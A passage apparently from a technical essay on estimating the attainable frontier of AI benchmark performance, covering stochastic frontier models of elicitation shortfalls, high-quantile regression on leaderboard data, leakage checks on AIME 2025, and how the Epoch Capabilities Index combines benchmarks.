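| Observed score | Gap from frontier (logits) | Expected shortfall | Expected noise |
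|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | −1.30 | 1.17 | −0.13 |
| 50% | −0.50 | 0.455 | −0.045 |
| 62% | 0.00 | 0.15 | +0.15 |
| 70% | +0.35 | 0.08 | +0.43 |

A score exactly at the frontier still has an expected shortfall of 0.15 logits, because a slightly flawed set-up with a little good luck is more likely than a perfect set-up with no luck.

These are averages over a wide range of possibilities. For the 50% score, a 95% interval for the shortfall runs from 0.10 to 0.82 logits, so the expected accuracy of that group's set-up could be anywhere from 42% to 60%. Jondrow and colleagues stress that this uncertainty doesn't shrink as the sample grows. A thousand scores from other groups would let us estimate σᵤ and σᵥ precisely, but would give us almost no more information about the luck in this group's score.

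Their own example, a set of 111 steam-electric power plants, had the same limit. Average inefficiency was about 9.6%. The least efficient plant had an estimated inefficiency of 37%, with an interval from 27% to 47% that left out the uncertainty in the estimated scales.

Repeated observations of the same unit help in estimating its shortfall, which is why Schmidt and Sickles (1984), in *Production Frontiers and Panel Data*, used data that follow each firm over time. An AI evaluator can get such data more easily than an economist can, by rerunning the same set-up. If the noise is independent between runs, ten runs shrink the interval for the shortfall to about a third of its width with one run.

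### Adapting the model to benchmarks

The economists' version doesn't account for benchmark scores being counts of right answers. A model that gets none of 50 questions right has a logit of minus infinity, and a score from 500 questions should get more weight than one from 50. Adding a binomial layer solves both problems. The statistical model calculates F − u + v in logits, converts it to a probability p with the sigmoid curve, and treats the number of right answers as a draw from a binomial distribution, which describes how many successes to expect in n independent attempts when each succeeds with probability p. Working in logits this way is called using a logit link.

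In a one-sided error model, the binomial layer also lets the analyst estimate part of the noise before looking at any scores. At an accuracy near 50%, it implies a standard deviation of about 0.2 logits on a 100-question test and 0.09 on a 500-question test. The noise term v then has to cover only the variation beyond binomial sampling, and the analyst depends less on skewness to separate noise from shortfall.

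*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from AISI, describes the nearest existing toolkit, a framework for analysing evaluation results with hierarchical Bayesian models. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over plausible values of each unknown quantity, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. A hierarchical model groups the results, for instance runs within tasks and tasks within subjects, and uses data from each group to improve the estimates for the others. The estimate for a task with only three runs therefore draws on results from similar tasks, while the estimate for a task with three hundred depends mostly on its own runs. Luettgau and colleagues say the approach gives stable estimates even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, which matters because one agent task can cost hundreds of dollars in tokens.

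The framework can already include the effects of a scaffold or of reasoning effort. A summary of the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* work describes a test of four language models on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks, at different levels of reasoning effort. More effort helped some of the models. Models solved many tasks either always or never, so success rates clustered near 0% and 100%. A beta-binomial distribution, which lets the success probability vary, fitted the results better than a plain binomial. An analyst who leaves out this extra variation will mistake some noise for shortfall, or be too confident in the estimates of both.

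In the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *HiBayES* framework as published, an effect of this kind can raise or lower a score, and the model estimates average performance under the stated conditions. It has no term for a shortfall, which could only lower a score. An analyst could add one without building everything else from scratch, because the HiBayES software reads logs from Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, and accepts custom statistical models as plugins.

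### One full model

The following version suits evaluators who have tested each of several AI models several times, with several scaffolds and token budgets. A condition is one scaffold at one token budget. The letter i stands for the AI model, j for the condition and r for the run.

kᵢⱼᵣ ~ Binomial(nᵢⱼᵣ, pᵢⱼᵣ)

logit(pᵢⱼᵣ) = Fᵢ − uᵢⱼ + vᵢⱼᵣ

uᵢⱼ ~ Half-normal(σⱼ)

ln σⱼ = a + c + d × log₁₀(B/bⱼ)

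vᵢⱼᵣ ~ Normal(0, σᵥ)

Fᵢ ~ Normal(μ, τ)

The sign ~ means "follows the distribution". The first line is the binomial layer, with k right answers out of n questions. In the second line, each AI model has a single frontier and a separate shortfall for each condition, and each run has its own noise. Repeated runs of a model under the same condition therefore share a shortfall.

The fourth line sets the typical size of the shortfall. B is the budget at which the analyst wants to estimate the frontier, bⱼ is the budget allowed, which cannot exceed B, and c is an adjustment for each scaffold. When bⱼ equals B, the last term disappears, but some shortfall remains because a bad prompt can still lower the score.

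The priors below are reasonable starting points for an ordinary benchmark. The number after "half-normal" is the scale.

| Quantity | Prior | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| μ, the average frontier | Normal(0, 1.5) | Very probably between 5% and 95% |
| τ, the spread of frontiers between AI models | Half-normal(1) | Leading and weak models may differ by several logits |
| a, the baseline size of shortfalls | Normal(ln 0.5, 0.5) | Scale of about 0.5 logits, very probably between 0.2 and 1.3 |
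| c, one for each scaffold | Normal(0, 0.3) | A scaffold may shrink or enlarge typical shortfalls by a factor of up to about 1.8 |
| d, the effect of budget | Half-normal(0.5) | A tenfold cut in budget enlarges typical shortfalls, probably by a factor of less than 2.7 |
| σᵥ, noise beyond binomial luck | Half-normal(0.2) | Very probably less than 0.4 logits |

Software then draws thousands of combinations of these quantities that are consistent with the priors and the results. Converting each draw of Fᵢ to a percentage gives a range for that model's attainable accuracy. On a multiple-choice test with a guessing rate g, the second line should rescale the sigmoid to run from g to 100%, so that p never falls below chance. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) uses such a floor in its scaling laws, which predict benchmark scores from model size and training data.

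The priors on the shortfalls can't be vague. If a shortfall of ten logits were as plausible as one of half a logit, a score of 50% would be compatible with almost any frontier above it. *Flexible linear mixed models with improper priors for longitudinal and survival data* (2016) gives conditions under which stochastic frontier models have a valid posterior even when some priors are improper, meaning so vague that their probabilities don't add up to one. One condition is that the shortfalls have a proper distribution.

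The model above also uses the same d for every AI model. McFadyen and colleagues found that the effect of budget differs between models, so an analyst with enough data should let d vary. The half-normal draws are also independent, so an AI model can by chance get a larger shortfall at a larger budget. An analyst with a full curve of scores against budget would do better to build the shortfall from non-negative steps, so that it never grows as the budget increases.

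### How the method fails

The best-known failure of these models occurs when the scores have a longer tail on the right than on the left, the opposite of what the model assumes. Maximum likelihood then sets the shortfall scale to zero and returns the ordinary regression line, as *Nonparametric Tests of Tail Behavior in Stochastic Frontier Models* (2020) explains. The result is an estimate of the average score instead of the frontier.

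This can happen by chance alone. When σᵤ and σᵥ are equal, the true skewness is only −0.14, and about three in ten samples of 100 scores will skew right. With the larger shortfalls of the running example, roughly one in ten samples of 25 scores will. Simulations by Aigner and colleagues, using samples of 50 and a true frontier of 1.0, show that the estimate is poor even without a complete collapse. When σᵤ was 1.66 times σᵥ, the estimated frontier averaged 0.88. When the ratio was 0.83, it averaged 0.55. The average observation was about 0.49, so the method recovered only about an eighth of the distance from there to the true frontier. Samples of 100 gave no better estimates.

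Economists still list wrong skewness among the method's main problems. *Mixed Frequency Stochastic Frontier Model* (2026) also mentions fits that fail to converge, and reports that reparameterizing the skew-normal distribution makes estimation more stable. In the Bayesian version above, the shortfall scale doesn't collapse to zero because the priors keep it positive. But if the data contain little information about the shortfalls, the posterior for σⱼ will closely resemble its prior, and the estimated frontier will depend mainly on the analyst's guess. Plotting the prior and posterior together shows whether this has happened.

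The wrong skew can also arise systematically, rather than by chance. Suppose a new kind of scaffold adds one logit, and only 20% of testers have adopted it. Most scores then cluster at the low level and a few lie well above it, so the distribution is skewed to the right. The model would estimate that shortfalls are zero even though most testers lack the most important technique. If half the testers had the scaffold, the distribution would be symmetric and the model would still estimate no shortfall. Its estimate would be sensible only once most testers had adopted the scaffold.

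That example breaks the assumption that u is half-normal. *Robust Nonparametric Stochastic Frontier Analysis* (2024) calls the half-normal shape widely used and keeps it, but nothing about how people test AI models guarantees that shortfalls follow it. *Technical efficiency and inefficiency* (2019) cites a finding that assuming an exponential distribution when the true one is half-normal makes little difference to estimates of firms' efficiency. But elicitation shortfalls often come in distinct steps, since a tool is either available or not. If true shortfalls take only a few distinct values, the usual model can even get the direction of an effect wrong, so an evaluator might conclude that a scaffold hurts performance when it helps.

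The choice between a half-normal and an exponential shortfall also matters more for estimating a frontier than for ranking. In the running example, fitting an exponential shortfall to the average, spread and skewness of the scores gives a mean shortfall of 0.29 logits instead of 0.48, and a frontier of about 58% instead of 62%. More data would not remove this difference if the fit uses only those three quantities, and distinguishing the two shapes by finer details of the distribution would take a large sample.

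One response is to fit several distribution shapes and average the results, weighting each by how well it explains the data, as *Stochastic Frontier Analysis with Generalized Errors* (2020) does for a wide family of distributions. This is a good way to find out how much the answer depends on the shape, but it can't help if the true shape is not among those fitted.

The third failure comes from contaminated scores. Suppose an AI model's only result is 80%, obtained by looking up the answers. Under the one-sided error model, a typical score falls below the frontier. With the scales of the running example and little prior information about that AI model, the estimated frontier is therefore about 87%, so the correction for weak testing adds about 7 points to a score that cheating had already inflated.

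With many scores for one AI model, contamination can push the estimate up or down. In a sample of 50 scores that follows the running example except for one false 80%, maximum likelihood raises the frontier estimate from 62% to about 64% if the analyst fixes σᵤ and σᵥ at their true values. If the analyst instead estimates the scales from the skewness, the high score offsets much of the left tail and the estimate drops to about 59%. With two such scores, the sample skews right and this method's estimate falls to the average, about 52%. A noise distribution with heavier tails, such as Student's t, makes the fit less sensitive to one extreme score, but it may also discount a genuine breakthrough, so reading the transcripts behind the highest scores is safer.

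### Weak testing or weak training?

When the data contain one score for each of many AI models, u reflects differences in capability as well as poor elicitation. A model that scores 40% when the frontier for its date is 62% might be a strong model tested badly or a weak one tested well, and the equation gives the same u in either case.

Maia Polo and colleagues built their scaling laws on a function from stochastic frontier analysis. Each family of language models has its own constant, which they interpret as its efficiency in turning computation into skill. The constant absorbs every hidden factor particular to the family, such as data quality and later training. If the standard test uses a prompt format that works best for one family but not for another, the constant includes that difference too. This doesn't matter for predicting scores on the same test, which was their aim, but it would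 make the constant a poor guide to which family has the most unused ability.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) addresses a related problem, the confusion of ability with model size. Statistical models borrowed from psychology are used to infer abilities from benchmark scores without accounting for model size, and the abilities found this way often turn out to be a proxy for size. Scaling laws include size but not measurement error. Kearns combines the two approaches in a model where size predicts ability, and ability predicts the scores with some error. A frontier model could likewise use size or compute to predict Fᵢ, so that some differences in training would no longer be counted in u. However, Kearns's model treats the errors as ordinary measurement error, so it does not estimate how far elicitation fell short.

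Testing the same AI model repeatedly under several conditions is the only way to tell whether a low score comes from weak testing or weak training. If a model scores about 40% with five quite different scaffolds, weak training is the better explanation. If it scores 40% with one scaffold and 60% with another, weak testing accounts for at least 20 points of the shortfall in the lower score.

Even then, the separation is incomplete. Jo and Wilson prove a version of this result for question wording. If a benchmark's questions share a style of wording, adding a constant to the model's true accuracy and subtracting it from the effect of the wording doesn't change the predicted data. In 38 of their 56 experiments, the original wording gave systematically different results from reworded questions, with no consistent direction. Averaging over many wordings solves Jo and Wilson's problem, but averaging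 can't identify a frontier. In the statistical model above, adding the same constant to Fᵢ and to all of AI model i's shortfalls doesn't change any prediction. Some values of Fᵢ are more plausible than others only because of the shape assumed for the distribution of shortfalls.

How much the extra conditions help depends on that shape. Suppose one scaffold gives 60%, after enough runs to average out the noise, and the shortfall scale is known to be 0.6 logits. With no other information about the AI model, the median estimate of the frontier is 69%, with a 5% chance that the frontier is above 83%. If three other scaffolds give 50%, 55% and 58%, the median falls to 64%, and the level that the frontier has a 5% chance of exceeding falls to 71%. A frontier of 83% would mean that all four scaffolds fell more than a logit short, which is unlikely if their shortfalls are independent.

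However, scaffolds often share code and design choices. If all four had the same fault, their scores would agree and the narrow range would be wrong. A useful set of conditions therefore varies the things most likely to matter, such as memory, tools, budget and light fine-tuning, and includes at least one set-up built by different people.

### Use in AI so far

No published AI forecast appears to use a skewed or one-sided likelihood, the part of a statistical model that gives the probability of each score. The method is well established in economics but almost untested in AI forecasting.

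Several works come close to such a model. *Sloth* takes its production function from stochastic frontier analysis, but Maia Polo and colleagues fit it with the Huber loss, which treats errors above and below the curve alike, so, as they note, the fit approximates the median. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) cites Aigner and colleagues and applies the economics of production to language models, but its frontier is the lowest expected cost of a correct answer among the available models, with no separate term for noise. Krakauer fits growth curves to the running maximum, and Zhang and colleagues fit a boundary near the top of the scores at each level of compute.

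*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) deals with elicitation most directly. It predicts a Chatbot Arena rating from the release date, and then a benchmark score from the rating. For SWE-Bench, Cybench and the research benchmark RE-Bench, it makes one forecast for unoptimised agents and another for agents with better scaffolds, tools and prompts. This split needs no assumption about the shape of u, and it shows readers how much the extra elicitation adds. But the high-elicitation forecast is based on the best scaffolds available at the time, so it includes any shortfall that remained in them.

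A lack of suitable data may partly explain why nobody has gone further. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast capability milestones and became an audit of the evidence. Public records seldom gave both a system's capability and the resources behind it, evaluation protocols changed, and many of the repeated observations came from a few sources. A one-sided error model needs records of several independent groups testing the same AI model under conditions they report in full. Until such records exist, the error model is most reliable when a single organisation applies it to its own logged, repeated tests and reports the estimate for at least two shapes of u.

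## Estimating the frontier as a high quantile

The one-sided error model only works if the analyst can guess the shape of the distribution of shortfalls. Quantile regression doesn't require that guess. The analyst picks a level, such as 98%, and fits a curve with that share of the scores on or below it. A single abnormally high score can raise the running maximum by any amount but barely moves this curve, and carelessly run tests lower the curve less than they lower an average.

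### The pinball loss

Unlike least squares, quantile regression, which Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced in 1978, charges different prices for misses above and below the curve. For a score y and a curve at height q, the pinball loss at level τ is

τ × (y − q) if the score is above the curve

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if the score is below it

With τ at 0.98, a score one point above the curve adds 0.98 to the loss, and a score one point below adds 0.02. A score above the curve therefore adds 49 times as much as one equally far below it.

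To see why this leads to the 98% quantile, take 100 scores and a flat line with five of them above it. Raising the line slightly reduces the loss by 0.98 per point for each of those five scores, or 4.90 in total, and increases it by 0.02 per point for each of the other 95, or 1.90 in total. The reduction is larger, so the line should go up. Once only two scores remain above it, the reduction and the increase are both 1.96, so there is no reason to move further. Only the number of scores on each side matters, so the line would stay where it was if the top score were 99% instead of 80%.

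The same loss can fit a curve that rises with training compute. The analyst still has to choose a shape for that curve, but not for the distribution of the scores around it.

### Attainable accuracy for a given training compute

Zhang and colleagues used this method to estimate attainable accuracy. They combined about 5,000 existing results with about 2,000 new ones, for model checkpoints (saved versions of models) dating from 2022 to 2026. Most of the existing results come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which publicly ranked models with openly available weights until it closed in March 2025. The new tests followed the leaderboard's procedure.

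Each checkpoint's horizontal position is the pretraining compute of its base model, the model its makers started from. Many checkpoints share a position, including 633 versions of Llama 3 8B in the leaderboard data.

The fitted curve is

q(z) = y₀ + L × sigmoid(a + βz)

where z is the base-10 logarithm of compute. The accuracy starts from a floor of y₀ and approaches a ceiling of y₀ + L, which cannot exceed 100%. Zhang and colleagues do not allow β to be negative, so extra compute never lowers the curve. They also round off the corner in the pinball loss to make it easier to minimise. As a result, a score two points below the curve still pulls it upwards, with about a quarter of the force of a score far above it, and the curve tends to settle slightly higher than the exact 98% quantile.

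The table gives the curve's height at 10^24 operations.

| Benchmark | Subject | Attainable accuracy | Change between periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% | Rose early on |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 56.3% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9% | Kept rising |
| MUSR | Multi-step reasoning | 53.5% | Stable |
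| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Stable |

Training after pretraining matters much more on some of these tests than on others. Base models scored close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but far below it on IFEval and MATH Level 5. Base models trained with more compute also quite often scored lower than ones trained with less, whereas the upper edge of the scores after further training rose much more consistently with compute. Compute is therefore a better predictor of the score a base model can reach after further training than of its score before that training.

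The relationship is less consistent among closed models from leading companies, for which there are fewer results. Using data from Epoch AI, Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rose with compute on GPQA Diamond, but not on MATH Level 5 or on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

### How well the curves fitted later models

To test the curves, Zhang and colleagues split the leaderboard into four periods ending in June, September and December 2024 and March 2025. They fitted a curve to each of the first three periods and checked it against the next, using only the range of compute that both covered. Within each band of compute, they compared the share of later scores on or below the curve with the intended 98%. The average difference, which they call the calibration error, was 2.2 percentage points for the sigmoid and 3.6 for a flat line that ignores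 compute. More flexible options did slightly worse than the sigmoid, at 2.4 points for a smooth curve with more freedom to bend and 2.8 for a separate constant in each band.

An average error of 2.2 points is large for a curve meant to leave only 2% of scores above it. If the curve is too high, the error can be at most 2 points, which happens when every later score falls below it. A larger error can only come from too many models scoring above the curve. The average of 2.2 therefore means that in at least one band more than 4% of later models did so, over twice the intended share.

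For the same reason, an error within 2 points on the four stable benchmarks proves little by itself, because a curve far too high would also meet that standard. The pinball loss on later models is a useful second check because it grows with the distance between the curve and the scores below it. This loss also stayed steady on those four benchmarks.

The newly tested models provide better evidence because some date from as late as March 2026, a year after the leaderboard closed, and some belong to families it never included, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The leaderboard's curves still lay above nearly all these models' scores, except on MATH Level 5.

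The mathematics curve moved a long way. In a separate fit based on model size and release date, Zhang and colleagues estimated the 98% level for a model with 13 billion parameters. Between the earliest and latest dates in the data, it rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The MMLU-Pro estimate probably rose, even though the curve was stable at a given compute, because developers now train small models on far more text, which takes more compute.

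Longer training probably explains some of the rise in mathematics too, but not most of it. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a 13-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 operations. The curve based on compute gives 54% for that many operations because it pools models from different dates. The two fits use different data and are not strictly comparable, but a developer who planned to use 10^24 operations in 2026 and expected 54% on MATH Level 5 would greatly underestimate the achievable score.

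### Why Zhang and colleagues did not use the best score

A curve fitted through the best score in each band of compute would partly measure how popular each base model was. The highest score tends to rise with the number of attempts, and the bands contain very different numbers of models.

Isolated high scores are another problem. A model called Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5. The next-best models built on the same small base scored 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they argue that other developers usually reproduce an improvement that is real and widely useful, while an isolated spike may come from leaked questions or training aimed at the test.

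They add that later data can contradict a quantile estimate, since about 2% of new models should exceed it. A curve through the best scores doesn't predict what share of future models will land above it. A developer planning a training run also wants to know what a competitive team can reach in a limited number of attempts, which the luckiest result ever recorded doesn't show.

This last argument is reasonable, but Zhang and colleagues overstate it when they describe the quantile as performance that a developer can expect "with high probability". By definition, only about 2% of the models at a given level of compute exceed the curve. A random sample of 50 of these models would have a 64% chance of including at least one above it. A strong laboratory may well reach the curve on most of its attempts, but that depends on how its methods compare with everyone else's.

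Resistance to freak results also has a drawback. Zhang and colleagues warn that if an under-represented family of models or training recipe consistently scores higher at the same compute, the true boundary could lie above their curve. Suppose 1% of the models in a band use a recipe that beats all the others. All of them can lie above the curve while barely moving it. If the recipe's share grows to 5%, the curve jumps into the middle of that group, and the best two fifths of the group are still above it.

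A real breakthrough therefore looks just like the Benchmaxx model at first. A forecaster may recognize it some months late. The delay is more serious for someone checking a safety threshold, because a single developer with a rare recipe could cross it. Scores far above the curve need individual investigation, however the fitting method treats them.

### Testing fewer models

Fitting these curves takes thousands of test runs, so Zhang and colleagues also designed an algorithm to choose which models to test. They treat a model's parameter count as the cost of testing it. The algorithm starts with a few models at the extremes of compute and near the steepest part of a rough initial curve, then repeatedly adds the model that most improves the estimate per unit of cost. It measures improvement as the reduction in the curve's average expected uncertainty, plus a bonus for covering bands with few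 models so far.

About 20% of the full testing budget gave curves close to those from all the data, and 5% was enough for GPQA and MUSR. Some of this saving is presumably possible because hundreds of models share a base and many of them add little information, so a random selection might do nearly as well. The algorithm chooses models by compute and size alone, so it could easily skip the few trained with a new recipe.

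### A test for leaked questions on AIME 2025

Leaked questions affect a high quantile less than a maximum, but they still matter if many models have trained on them. Zhang and colleagues checked for such leakage on the 2025 AIME. Only models released from 6 February 2025 onward could have trained on its questions. All the models were newer than MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, so any of them might have trained on it.

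If both scores are sigmoid functions of compute, their logits should have a roughly straight-line relationship. Zhang and colleagues therefore fitted

logit(AIME score) = α + β × logit(MATH-500 score) + γ × D + error

where D is 1 for models released after the competition and 0 for the rest. Widespread leakage would make γ positive, because the later models would do better on the AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict.

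Across 90 models, γ was positive, but a shift at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time if there were no real difference (p = 0.15). This is weak evidence of leakage, and Zhang and colleagues say that modest effects remain possible. Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because developers may have made real progress on problems of AIME difficulty, which would also raise γ. If the newer models had also seen more of the MATH-500 questions, both scores would be inflated and γ could miss the leakage.

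### What a level of 98% assumes

Economists who estimate frontiers with quantiles must choose which quantile level to use. Fusco, Benedetti and Vidoli (2022), in *Stochastic frontier estimation through parametric modelling of quantile regression coefficients*, report that earlier researchers preferred levels from 0.8 to 0.975, and consider this choice very subjective. Jradi, Parmeter and Ruggiero (2019), in *Quantile estimation of the stochastic frontier model*, showed that under the one-sided model the frontier lies at a specific quantile, which depends on the relative sizes of shortfall and noise.

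A short geometric argument gives that quantile. A score falls below the frontier when its noise v is smaller than its shortfall u. Write u as σᵤ|A| and v as σᵥB, where A and B are independent standard normal variables, and plot |A| across and B upwards. The points fill the right half of the plane, with the same share in every direction from the origin. Scores below the frontier are the points below a line through the origin with slope σᵤ/σᵥ. The angle between that line and the horizontal is arctan(σᵤ/σᵥ), so the region below it covers π/2 + arctan(σᵤ/σᵥ) of the half-plane's total angle of π. Dividing by π gives

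share of scores below the frontier = 1/2 + arctan(σᵤ/σᵥ)/π

In the running example, σᵤ is 0.6 and σᵥ is 0.2. Their ratio is 3, its arctangent is 1.249, and the frontier of 62% lies at about the 90th percentile of the scores. The 98th percentile is 0.71 logits, or 67%, which is five percentage points above the frontier. The table shows how these results change as the noise varies and the shortfall scale stays at 0.6 logits.

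| Noise scale (logits) | Shortfall scale ÷ noise scale | Percentile where the frontier lies | Estimate from the 98% level (true frontier 62%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 75th | 80% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 90th | 67% |
| 0.09 | 6.7 | 95th | 64% |
| 0.0375 | 16 | 98th | 62% |

A level of 98% is exactly right only if the shortfall scale is about 16 times the noise scale. Chance produces a noise scale of roughly 0.09 on a 500-question test, so on a long benchmark the resulting error may be only a point or two. The level also suits the leaderboard data better than repeated tests of one model, because u in the leaderboard data includes differences in training, which are probably much larger than the noise.

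An analyst can estimate the level from the scores. The procedure that Fusco and colleagues describe fits a curve at 0.50, 0.51 and so on up to 0.99, and for each one calculates the average gap between the scores and the curve, along with the average size of the gap ignoring its sign. These imply a level:

implied level = 1/2 + arcsin(−average gap / average size of gap)/π

The analyst keeps the curve whose own level is closest to the implied level. At the true frontier in the running example, the ratio inside the brackets is 0.949 and the implied level is again 0.90. Fusco and colleagues applied two versions of the procedure to 43 rice farms in the Philippines and got levels of 0.89 and 0.90, which correspond to shortfalls about three times the scale of the noise.

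However, this procedure requires the analyst to assume a distribution for the shortfalls, which quantile regression was supposed to avoid. The formula holds for half-normal shortfalls. With the exponential shortfalls fitted earlier to the running example, the estimated frontier of 58% lies at about the 76th percentile. Jradi, Parmeter and Ruggiero (2021), in *Quantile estimation of stochastic frontiers with the normal-exponential specification*, developed the corresponding method for exponential shortfalls, but the analyst still has to decide which distribution applies. Papadopoulos and Parmeter (2022), in *Quantile Methods for Stochastic Frontier Analysis*, document several conflicts between quantile regression and stochastic frontier analysis and propose ways to overcome them.

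High quantiles are also unstable, because few scores lie near them. In the rice data, the ordinary quantile estimates became volatile above a level of about 0.8. Fusco and colleagues reduce this volatility by making the curve's coefficients change smoothly with the level, so that every score helps to determine every curve. Their method also helps to stop a 95% curve from crossing above a 98% curve, an impossible result that can occur when each curve is fitted separately.

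With 50 scores for one AI model, on average only one lies above the 98% level, so the estimate is little better than the highest or second-highest score. A 90% level would be steadier and, if shortfalls and noise resemble those in the running example, closer to the frontier. Reporting several levels is useful because the differences show how much the estimate depends on the choice of level. In the running example, levels of 80%, 90%, 95% and 98% give estimates of 59%, 62%, 65% and 67%.

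### Shortfalls that every score shares

A quantile also depends on who did the testing. Suppose we add to the running example an equal number of careless testers, whose scores are all very low. The 98% quantile of the combined scores is then the 96% quantile of the original ones, and the estimate drops from 67% to about 65% although the model hasn't changed.

A weakness common to all the tests causes a larger error in the high quantile, as it does in the best score. If every tester in the running example also used a scaffold that lowered the model's performance by 0.48 logits, the 98% level would drop from 67% to 56%, six points below the frontier.

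Zhang and colleagues' curves can't reveal such a weakness, because the old and new results come from the same testing procedure. The four stable curves may mean that developers have made little progress on those tests at a given level of compute, or that the newer models have abilities the shared procedure doesn't bring out.

A high quantile thus estimates what current practice achieves, and faults shared by all evaluators lower that estimate. To find those faults, evaluators have to depart from the common procedure. For instance, they could retest a dozen models that score near the curve, using more tokens, better tools and a different scaffold. If most of them then score well above the curve, the typical gap is a minimum estimate of how far the quantile falls short of what the models can achieve.

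## Combining benchmarks and projecting the frontier

The best score, the one-sided error model and the high quantile can track the frontier on a benchmark only while leading models still fail some of its questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years of release, and some within months. Tracking the frontier for longer therefore requires combining several benchmarks, and forecasting it requires extending the combined record beyond the latest scores.

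### Scores near the ceiling

If a model answers all 100 questions on a test correctly, any expected score above about 97% is consistent with that result at the 95% confidence level. This corresponds to an ability of about 3.5 logits or more, with no upper limit.

Estimates become less precise well before a model reaches a perfect score. On the same test, one more right answer raises the estimate by 0.04 logits for a model at 50%, but by 0.7 logits for a model at 98%. Progress also looks slower near the top. A frontier that rises by one logit a year gains 23 points in the year after it passes 50%, but only 3 points in the year after it passes 95%. A plot of the running maximum in percentages will therefore flatten even if models keep improving at the same rate. The elicitation gap is also hard to see near the top, because a scaffold worth half a logit adds less than one point at 98%.

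Faulty questions lower the highest score a model can legitimately reach on a benchmark. In its review of forecasts for 2025, Epoch AI says the error rate of SWE-bench Verified is probably 5% to 10%, which puts the ceiling at around 90% to 95%. An analyst who assumes a ceiling of 100% will mistake the faulty questions for extremely hard ones.

The same problem occurs at the bottom of the scale. Ho and colleagues point out that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is a much better model.

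A saturated score is still useful as a lower bound, and the binomial layer described earlier automatically treats it as one. The probability of getting 100 out of 100 is p^100, which barely changes once p is very close to 1, so the result rules out weak models but doesn't distinguish between strong ones. Methods that use a single logit value for each score require an arbitrary substitute for 100%, because its logit is infinite. Substituting 99% gives 4.6 logits, while 99.9% gives 6.9.

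### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Ho and colleagues developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It gives each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts

score = sigmoid(α × (C − D))

As in the Rasch model, a system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. When the questions are all about equally hard, scores rise from low to high over a small range of capability, so the slope α is high. Raising the score from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/α units of capability. With a slope of 4, that is 1.1 units, or about two years at the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimate.

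Models tested on more than one benchmark link those benchmarks together. Suppose benchmark A has a difficulty of 0, and both A and B have a slope of 4.

| Model | Score on A | Score on B | Implied capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 73% | Not tested | 0.25 |
| Second | 88% | 27% | 0.50 |
| Third | Not tested | 50% | 0.75 |

The second model scored 2 logits on A, so its capability is 2/4, or 0.5. It scored −1 logit on B, so B's difficulty is 0.25 units above the model's capability, or 0.75. The third model scored 50% on B, which means its capability equals B's difficulty, 0.75. It is half a unit ahead of the first model, although the two never took the same test.

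With real data, no set of values reproduces every score, so Ho and colleagues fitted the values by least squares, with a small penalty on extreme ones. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so they fixed the units by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. The published index rescales the values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. By September 2026, it covered 264 models and 59 benchmarks.

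The fitted difficulty of a new, hard benchmark is the least reliable estimate, because most models score near zero on it, where the sigmoid is almost flat. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. A forecast of when models will master one would then predict too late a date.

Reducing each model to one number also hides specialisation. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than their overall capability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The frontier for coding can therefore be higher than the leading model's index suggests.

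### Best scores and separate settings

Epoch AI takes each model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort and hosting company, to capture the upper end of the model's abilities. It combines settings only for models with the same name and release date, and leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark scores.

The index takes the maximum score within each benchmark, then roughly averages across benchmarks. One lucky result therefore moves it less than it would move a leaderboard, but heavily tested models keep some of their advantage. If six effort levels make no real difference on a set of 100-question benchmarks, the best of the six scores on each will still be 0.25 logits too high on average because of luck. With a slope of 4, that adds 0.06 units to the model's estimated capability, or about six weeks of progress.

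The rule can also produce a combination of scores that no single setting achieved. If a model scores 80% in mathematics and 60% on puzzles at high effort, and 75% and 65% at medium effort, the index uses 80% and 65%. That is a fair estimate of the model's frontier for a user who can choose the effort level for each kind of task, but one who must use the same level for everything will do a little worse.

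A separate Bayesian version of the index, from summer 2026, treats each effort setting as a separate entry. Its frontier is the score of the best single setting, which will usually be somewhat lower than a score that combines the best results from all settings. Keeping the settings apart also shows how much extra effort adds on the common scale, information that the best-score rule discards. But it makes the data very sparse, with about six scores per entry on average and only 6% of the possible results available.

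### Four skills instead of one

This version also replaces the single capability with four. In the fit, one is defined mainly by abstract puzzles, one by science and mathematics, one by long tasks such as software work, and one by older question-answering tests. Each benchmark has a weight for each capability, which sets how much that capability counts towards the benchmark's score. The change was necessary because no single ranking can fit the scores of both human test-takers and AI models. Most people do nearly perfectly on the puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science, and many AI models do the reverse.

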